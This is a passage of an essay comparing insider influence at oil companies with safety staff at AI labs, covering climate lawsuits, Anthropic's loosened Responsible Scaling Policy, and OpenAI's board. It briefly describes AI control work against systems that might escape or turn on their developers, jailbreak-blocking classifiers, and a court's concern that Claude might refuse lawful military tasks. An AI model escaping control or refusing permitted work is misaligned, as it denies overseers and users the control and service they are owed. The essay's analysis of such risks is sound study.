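French campaigners have had more recent success. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas, and told the company to tighten its climate policies (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). A duty to account for emissions is much easier to meet than a duty to cut them by 45%. In *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, Sarliève (2026) therefore asks whether legislators will now do their part.

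American cities, counties and states have mostly sued oil companies for money to cover part of the cost of fires, floods and heat, arguing that the companies knew about the danger and hid it. If enough of them won, the cost of selling oil would include some of the harm it does. Plaintiffs can now use the warnings of Exxon's scientists, including Black's briefing and Cohen's memos, to show what the company's managers knew.

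The leading case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder and a second Colorado county sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor. The companies argue that state courts have no power to decide who pays for climate change. The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026, and the Trump administration urged it to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). A decision should come before the summer of 2027. Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court* (2026) counts more than two dozen pending suits that the decision could affect. A ruling for the companies might end most of them, while a ruling for Boulder would only let its own case proceed. No jury has heard the evidence in the eight years since Boulder sued.

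The ruling that comes closest to restricting oil production was made against the Norwegian state. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court held that the government had unlawfully approved three oil and gas fields in the North Sea. Officials had not considered the full climate impact, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). Because the fault lay in the assessment, the government can presumably try to approve the fields again with a better one. Even so, the lack of a valid permit can legally prevent a company from producing oil, which a falling share price or hostile press coverage cannot do.

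### Protest

Protesters rarely expect to persuade an oil company directly. They hope to move voters and politicians, who can change the law. They risk annoying people, but even an unpopular disruptive group may help the wider cause by making moderate groups look more reasonable. Sociologists call the effect of radicals on support for moderates a radical flank effect. It is positive when the moderates gain support and negative when the public blames them for the radicals' behaviour.

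The British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Ozden and Ostarek (2023), in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample before and after the protest. About 1,400 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. If the sample accurately reflected the population, about 1.75 million more people supported the group.

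The survey had no control group, and the annual UN climate summit opened the day before the blockade, so climate news could have caused some of the rise. But the people who moved towards Friends of the Earth were those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. That fits a positive radical flank effect better than a general rise in concern, although people who follow climate news closely might show the same pattern.

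In the same survey, however, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who had initially identified little with a moderate climate group. The blockade may therefore have strengthened sympathisers' support but hardened opponents' resistance, which is a problem if a law needs votes from both. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net-zero emissions target, but that its effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression are more ambiguous.

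Just Stop Oil ended its campaign in April 2025, after courts jailed several members. It claimed victory because the Labour government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Labour had many other reasons for that policy, and moderate groups had also lobbied for it, so how much the roadblocks contributed is unclear.

### The effect on output

Outsiders have made the oil business less respectable and more expensive to defend, and in parts of Europe they have changed the laws that govern it. They have also affected its financing in some places, though probably only slightly. None of this has visibly reduced the largest companies' output. Three European majors produced a combined 6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.74 million a year earlier, according to S&P Global. *ExxonMobil and Chevron top Q3 estimates on higher prices and strong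 output* (Chapman, 2026) reported that both companies were benefiting from record production in October 2026. Crude cost more than $100 a barrel that month because the war with Iran had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

Nobody can observe how much these companies would have produced without the campaigns. More expensive loans or the fear of a lawsuit may well have stopped some marginal projects. But most of the tactics don't affect demand for oil, and when the price is high, whichever company still produces it profits.

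Investors respond to that price too. Large funds backed Engine No. 1 after a year of heavy losses, and BP reversed course in 2025 under pressure for higher returns.

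## Why do worried people have more access at AI labs?

John Browne was unusual among oil executives because he took climate change seriously and ran BP. This combination has been more common at AI labs because people who feared AI helped found several of them. The labs also depend on researchers who are hard to replace, and some safety research makes their products better. Worried people who joined later have therefore had more access than Exxon's scientists did.

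### Worried founders and their funders

The companies that became Exxon, Shell and BP were all in business by 1909, decades before most scientists worried about global warming. Anyone at an oil company who took the danger seriously had to redirect a business that other people had built.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that he thought AI was the century's greatest risk, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said there was maybe a 5% chance, maybe a 50% chance, that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Legg later led the company's safety work, which included a "big red button" for stopping a misbehaving system, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a reprint of a 2017 profile.

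DeepMind raised its first money from people who took the same ideas seriously. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected AI to overtake humans. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the danger, and he introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, tells this story. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to a LessWrong review of the same book. Elon Musk and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, whom Fortune (2020) compares, were also early investors. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1%. DeepMind kept running short of money, and its founders sold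 it to Google in 2014.

OpenAI began as a response to that sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

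That December, OpenAI (2015) announced that it was a nonprofit and that funders including Musk, Altman and Thiel had committed $1 billion. Only one sentence of the announcement discussed the damage that human-level AI might do, so the emails are better evidence of the founders' fears. They also show that Musk feared a rival as much as the technology. He complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

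Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had been vice president of research and his sister Daniela vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn led the first funding round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Anthropic (2021) said the money would pay for research on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. People familiar with the split told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023).

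Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons for starting the company. They expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. They also thought safety researchers needed the largest models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods don't work on small models. A university could not afford the largest models, so the founders wanted a company that could build them and put safety first.

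Tallinn invested to "displace money that doesn't care", but the labs soon needed far more money than worried investors had. By April 2023, Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, more than twice the size of Tallinn's round. OpenAI later said it had to change its nonprofit structure to attract enough capital. Founding a company gave worried people authority that no Exxon scientist had, including the chance to design its board, but they then had to share that authority with investors who had other motives.

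### Scarce staff

Most worried people at the labs are employees with no such authority, and their access depends largely on being hard to replace, which lets them ask an employer for things other than money. In 2015 Altman thought of the field in terms of its top 50 or so people. On the day OpenAI launched, he heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Several could have earned much more elsewhere, and according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year.

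Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used labour economics to explain why AI staff had already won some arguments with management, as when Google employees objected to a military contract and the company did not renew it. Workers have bargaining power when a disagreement would cost their employer a lot and they can bear their own losses. Belfield considered five factors:

- **The product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company can't ride out a dispute by selling from stock. Companies such as Google also depend on consumers, who may dislike what they read about it.
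- **The structure of bargaining.** This favoured employers, because few technology workers had unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements.
- **The way the company produces.** AI research needs highly skilled people, and a skeleton crew can't keep it going.
- **The labour market.** Estimates of the number of qualified people ran from 22,400 to 300,000. Salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience suggested that there were too few.
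- **Willingness to act together.** In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Four of the five favoured the staff. Hassabis made the same point in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

Belfield expected universities to train many more people, and the supply of would-be safety researchers has grown quickly. MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its acceptance rate is barely higher than Harvard's. The labs have grown too. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding. A lab of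 that size can probably fill a junior safety post without much trouble.

Probably only a few hundred people across the industry would be hard for an AI lab to replace. They have led major research or run the largest training projects, and they know which experiments failed and why, which people can't learn from a degree. If they leave, they may also help a competitor. For example, the people who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's model, left and started Anthropic. Many of these hard-to-replace people work mainly on making AI more capable. A safety researcher whose skills are useful only for safety has less leverage.

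Oil companies also need skilled people and pay geologists and engineers well in a boom, but many universities teach petroleum engineering to a common standard, and contractors do much of the drilling. A company keeps its reserves when an engineer resigns, and a producing field needs fewer skilled people than the search for a new one. Most importantly, the staff Exxon needed were mostly not the ones worried about the climate, whereas an AI lab may depend on the same people who are worried about AI.

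### What a threat to leave is worth

An invented example shows how much this scarcity might achieve. Suppose that ten senior researchers ask their lab to delay a model by a month for more safety tests. The managers think each researcher has a 30% chance of leaving if they refuse and a 5% chance if they agree. Losing one would cost the company $20 million in recruitment, lost work and help to a rival. If the managers care only about money, they should agree when

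C < N × Δp × L

where C is the cost of the delay, N is the number of researchers, Δp is how much a refusal raises each one's chance of leaving, and L is the cost of losing one of them. The right-hand side is 10 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $50 million. The managers should therefore accept a delay that costs $40 million and refuse one that costs $400 million.

Even if all ten were certain to leave if refused and to stay otherwise, their threat would be worth only $200 million. Staff can therefore easily win fairly cheap concessions, but a costly one needs many more people, or a group whose joint departure would do more damage than the same number of separate resignations. Delays also cost more as the company's sales grow, so a threat that could have delayed a model in the company's early years might fail later, even if it is just as believable.

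Exxon's climate scientists had less leverage than AI lab staff because they cost less to replace and their demands would have cost the company more. If replacing each of ten modellers had cost $100,000, their strongest threat, to quit together, would have cost Exxon $1 million, while giving up a large gas field could have cost billions.

### Safety research that improves the product

Scarcity gives a lab a reason to keep its researchers happy, but the lab pays them to work on safety partly because the results are useful. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from an AI system and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the first system to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers including Paul Christiano and Amodei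 developed the method for modern AI systems in 2017, as a way to give AI goals that are too complicated to write down. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that ordinary people wanted to use.

According to Anthropic, safety researchers often debate whether RLHF counts as safety research, given that it also makes money. The company thinks it does, because later safety methods built on it. It also hopes that developers will invest more in safety once they see that safety work makes their models more valuable.

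Anthropic calls this kind of research alignment capabilities and distinguishes it from alignment science, which tests whether the methods work and looks for their limits. A better training method goes straight into the product, whereas a test may only reveal a reason not to release it. That result can help the company avoid a scandal, but it is much harder to persuade colleagues with a launch date of its value.

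Some climate measures also pay for themselves, as when an oil company repairs a leaking pipeline and has more gas to sell. But the main remedy is to sell less fuel, which Browne's target for BP did not require. A worried scientist at an oil company soon has to argue against the main business, whereas a safety researcher at an AI lab can spend years on work that management welcomes before having to ask for a delay. Good relations during those years are weak evidence of what will happen when the researcher asks.

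### Leaders who state the risk

Leaders of AI labs tend to be much more candid about the danger than Lee Raymond was at Exxon. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well, and that the results could be catastrophic. An employee who raises the subject there is repeating the company's stated view, so objecting takes less courage than it would have under Raymond.

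Transformer is more cynical about this candour. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, whereas AI executives, in its account, warn of catastrophe and then present their own company as the careful one that has to build the technology before someone worse does. This is a form of safety-washing, which means using safety work or language to look more careful than one is. But a sincere warning could serve the same commercial purpose, and staff can quote a warning back to their managers whatever its motive.

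Amodei thinks a careful company can improve the others through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, so rivals can adopt them. Its detailed reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry. Its practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

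The request uses the shortage of staff to put pressure on other companies. Some older evidence suggests that talented people will choose a lab on moral grounds. In December 2015, Altman reported that OpenAI's recruits were welcoming DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. However, that helped staff a new competitor, and nothing in the emails suggests it made DeepMind more careful.

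The evidence for Amodei's version is mostly his own word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic also want to seem a good fit. They may therefore cite one of its practices as their reason for choosing it, which leads the company they rejected to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. As with staff departures, a rival can be expected to copy a practice, such as publishing test results, if doing so would hurt it less than losing the candidates. But it is unlikely to give up a six-month lead to win over a few dozen engineers.

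Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is in effect also racing to superintelligence, and drawing others into both races. If its safety practices are far from good enough, as he believes, that is a bad tradeoff. Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for leading.

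### Did worried founders speed up the race?

Scott Alexander's critics worried that friendly relations with the labs would speed up AI. The labs' founding histories strengthen this objection, because worried people did much of the early work. Altman and Musk created OpenAI to compete with Google, and in February 2016 Musk warned that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Partly because of these results, they led the effort to train GPT-3. They published both pieces of work, and GPT-3 drew researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta towards larger language models. They then founded Anthropic, another competitor. Tallinn, who provided much of its early funding, was glad to have a lab focused on safety but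 also thought "this is proliferation".

The usual reply, which Altman gave at the beginning, is that others would have built the technology anyway. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the boom. One careful lab could not hold back the field, though OpenAI, the company that went ahead, had itself been founded by people worried about AI.

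The reply is also stronger evidence that chatbots would have come anyway than that they would have come as soon. Google had the design, the money and the computers, but its leaders fully committed to a single giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them. The worried founders may well have brought the boom forward by a few years. By their own reasoning, those years mattered because safety research needs time. Some of their defenders answer that an early start was useful because it gave researchers and the public weak systems to learn from before dangerous ones arrived. This defence is reasonable for GPT-3 but gets weaker as the models improve.

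Tallinn himself, one of the best-connected insiders in the field, came to doubt the strategy and turned to outsider pressure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and the labs he had funded didn't sign it. Anthropic told Semafor that its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more careful than the other labs, but he concluded that "Plan A failed" and that governments should limit the computing power companies may use to train new models.

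### Does automated research weaken the staff?

Belfield thought in 2020 that AI staff might lose power if universities trained enough new people or if the work became more routine. AI systems that can do the research are a larger threat to that power. In 2023, Anthropic was already describing how code-writing models made its researchers more productive. By November 2026, Amodei wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. His request suggests he did not think this was far off.

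In a survey experiment by Cullen and Li (2025), full-time American workers shared less of their expertise once they knew that an employer could train AI on records of their work. They had good reason to hold back, but one worker can't do much alone, because data from a single colleague already strengthens the employer's bargaining position against everyone else. AI researchers may be in a worse position than most workers, since nearly everything they produce is code or text, and their employers are experts at training models on both.

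Suppose that AI tools in the invented example cut the cost of losing a senior researcher from $20 million to $4 million. The ten researchers' threat would then be worth $10 million instead of $50 million, and the managers would no longer accept the $40 million delay. The tools may make a few people more expensive to lose, because someone who directs hundreds of AI agents does the work of a whole department. But a company can keep a handful of people content with money or promotion more easily than it can satisfy a thousand who have signed a petition.

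Automation is therefore probably reducing the power of ordinary engineers first and that of the most senior researchers last. This is a problem for anyone counting on the labs to slow down as they approach superintelligence, because by then their staff may have little power to insist on it.

### The two industries compared

The table applies the five conditions for insider influence to both industries.

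| What an insider needs | Oil companies | Frontier AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A motive to act | Some scientists had one, and occasionally a chief executive such as Browne | Several founders, some early investors and many safety researchers have one |
| Information | Good: Exxon's forecasts were about as accurate as independent ones | Good, because staff can study unreleased models, though some have much less access than others |
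| Authority over decisions | Scientists advised; Browne could decide, but only until he left | Founders who run a lab can decide, under pressure from investors and rivals; most safety staff advise |
| Being hard to replace | Climate scientists were easy to do without; engineers were not, but few of them objected | Senior researchers are very hard to replace and juniors increasingly easy; automation may weaken both |
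| Safety from retaliation | Exxon seems not to have punished its scientists' warnings, but they did not oppose it in public | Job offers from rivals protect the most sought-after staff; confidentiality agreements discourage speaking out |

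## What have safety-minded staff changed at the labs?

Safety researchers who can only advise have to persuade colleagues or do the safety work themselves. Their effect is hard to measure because companies seldom disclose who argued for what, and might have made the same changes for their own reasons. The best-documented cases involve testing new models and the rules Anthropic wrote for itself in 2023.

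### Release decisions

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, its staff and more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous uses and trained the model to refuse them. OpenAI would probably have done some of this anyway, since the same months of work made GPT-4 better at following instructions. Waiting also did OpenAI little commercial harm, because no rival had released a comparable model and OpenAI could launch ChatGPT on an older one in the meantime. By April 2025 the competition was much closer, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of months.

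The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is better evidence of staff influence. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards for any model that might help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Opus 4 was the first model to trigger them, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same month. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous questions and answers.

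Holden Karnofsky advised Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy before joining the company full-time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. Researchers worked on classifiers to block jailbreaks largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the products, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities, but they knew that the leadership had publicly committed to the goal. Karnofsky helped to invent the policy he is judging, though he admits he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

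The staff had changed the conditions of the launch, but Anthropic still launched the model. About a week earlier, Anthropic had also relaxed the security half of the same standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing a model.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The idea for such policies came partly from outside the labs. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Under these policies, a company would state in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability. Karnofsky hoped that companies would hurry to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, and that governments would find it easier to require what companies already did.

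Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its example for this, and thinks it also helped shape laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish similar frameworks. The example probably helped, but the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something anyway.

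Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes these loosened commitments:

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | It extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
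| May 2025 | It stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was the likelier danger |
| February 2026 | It dropped the commitment to pause whatever its competitors did | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
| July 2026 | It guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company was growing, and some of the information was very sensitive |

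Some revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to demand outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

The February 2026 change mattered most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave that impression, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments.

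Anthropic explained that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a risk threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It feared that no company could achieve the safeguards for the most capable models alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the strictest security standard "currently not possible". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

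Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. One of his arguments is that the promise made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to find that no model had. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating junior AI research, while admitting that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

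In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot. A third commenter raised Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments.

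Karnofsky is probably right that no leading lab would stop for years while its rivals continued. If so, the employees who called the policy binding were wrong about their own company, and the people who relied on them had no good way to find out. A safety-minded insider with far better access than Exxon's scientists ever had used that access to free his company from its promise to stop, because he believed this would reduce the risk.

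Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If the race is close and even one of those competitors can't make the argument, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

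### Risk reports

Anthropic's staff got more disclosure instead of the pause. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the reasons for going ahead, and includes unreleased models if they pose significantly greater risks. The reports grew out of a May 2025 report on the new weapons safeguards, which Karnofsky worked on. He noticed afterwards that when colleagues wanted to weaken a safeguard, somebody often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

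Safety-minded staff at Anthropic have had real but modest influence. Anthropic says its published safety goals are much more detailed than existing law requires, so the staff who designed the system probably won something that regulators would not have. At least 200 employees also see a complete report and can object if the public version is misleading. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to proceed. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

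### Ten people on the inside

Anthropic employs many people who worry about catastrophe. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers a company with hardly any. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. He imagines a rushed developer that occasionally talks about AI risk, but where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its own systems will turn against it.

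The ten safety-minded employees have little influence, so the company must find it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. Shlegeris concludes that their safety measures must use little computing power, perhaps 3% of the company's total, and hardly inconvenience anyone else, because other teams would undo anything that slowed them down. Within these limits, the ten could gather evidence of danger to win over colleagues, make it harder for an AI system to escape or do other serious damage, and try to build a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety work. He thinks they could reduce the risk substantially. He also wants outside researchers to develop methods that such a team could use with few resources, since far more worried people would be outside the company than inside it.

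Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One with experience at Google argued that almost every useful safety measure interferes with other people's work, because even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. The same commenter thought that ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the computing budget, but that 0.3% was more realistic because safety work needs less computing than training large models and managers would value it less. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Others pointed out that the company could stop hiring people who worry about AI, or move its most dangerous project into a small trusted group that excludes them.

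Even the pessimistic commenter thought a team could do useful work with 0.3%, so the disagreement is mostly about how much. Nobody involved expects the ten to stop the company from building the system. They can only make it somewhat safer, and the company can remove them at any time.

### Project Maven

Staff have more power when thousands of them object together. In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

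Google would almost certainly have renewed the contract without the protest, since its executives had defended the work and hoped for more of it. But they had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, and Google's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. Losing even a few dozen sought-after engineers could have cost the company more than the contract was worth.

Other companies, including Palantir, continued the project, so the protest affected Google's role more than the military's capabilities. Google's change did not last. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

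### The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

Eight years after Maven, AI staff supported Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The company sold Claude for national security work, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

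Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Their employers stood to gain if the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a competitor.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. But Hegseth had used two laws, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his decision under the other one by two votes to one (Reuters (2026),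 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The dispute was therefore still unresolved then, and the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

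The brief showed that worried staff at competing labs would support each other in public, but it is hard to credit it with more. The judges had to decide questions about procurement law and retaliation, and Anthropic had refused Hegseth's terms before the brief existed. The company says the Pentagon's decision has cost it billions of dollars in business. No employee petition has won a concession close to that size. Amodei could accept such a loss because he runs the company and cared about the two restrictions, much as John Browne could commit BP to cutting its emissions.

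### Which decisions can staff move?

Staff have had the most success with decisions that require the company to give up some labour, computing power or minor revenue. They have influenced which questions a model refuses, how much the company publishes about its risks, and whether it keeps a small contract. The earlier rule of thumb about threats to leave predicts this pattern. Sometimes staff don't need a threat, because colleagues are willing to help and nobody senior objects.

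Safety-minded staff have had much less success in slowing development. There is no public case of them persuading a leading lab to abandon its next major model, and the clearest written promise to pause was dropped before it had stopped anything. Staff are least persuasive on this question because many executives already share their fears but disagree about what a pause by one company would achieve.

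Employees also unite over issues other than safety. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in order to bring back the chief executive the board had fired. In July 2026, lab employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI, which their colleagues had not managed to change from within.

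## What happened when insiders used formal power?

OpenAI designed its board so that people with no financial stake could put the mission above profit. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it once, in November 2023, to dismiss Sam Altman. OpenAI's staff defied them, and Altman was back within five days.

### OpenAI's original design

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money while limiting their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

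OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. Its duty was to the mission of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity, and only a minority of directors could own a stake. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped at that point. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

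Several directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. By November six remained, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

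### Why the board acted

Sutskever gave his account under oath in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the request of the three outside directors, he had written a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He conceded that he had relied heavily on second-hand information.

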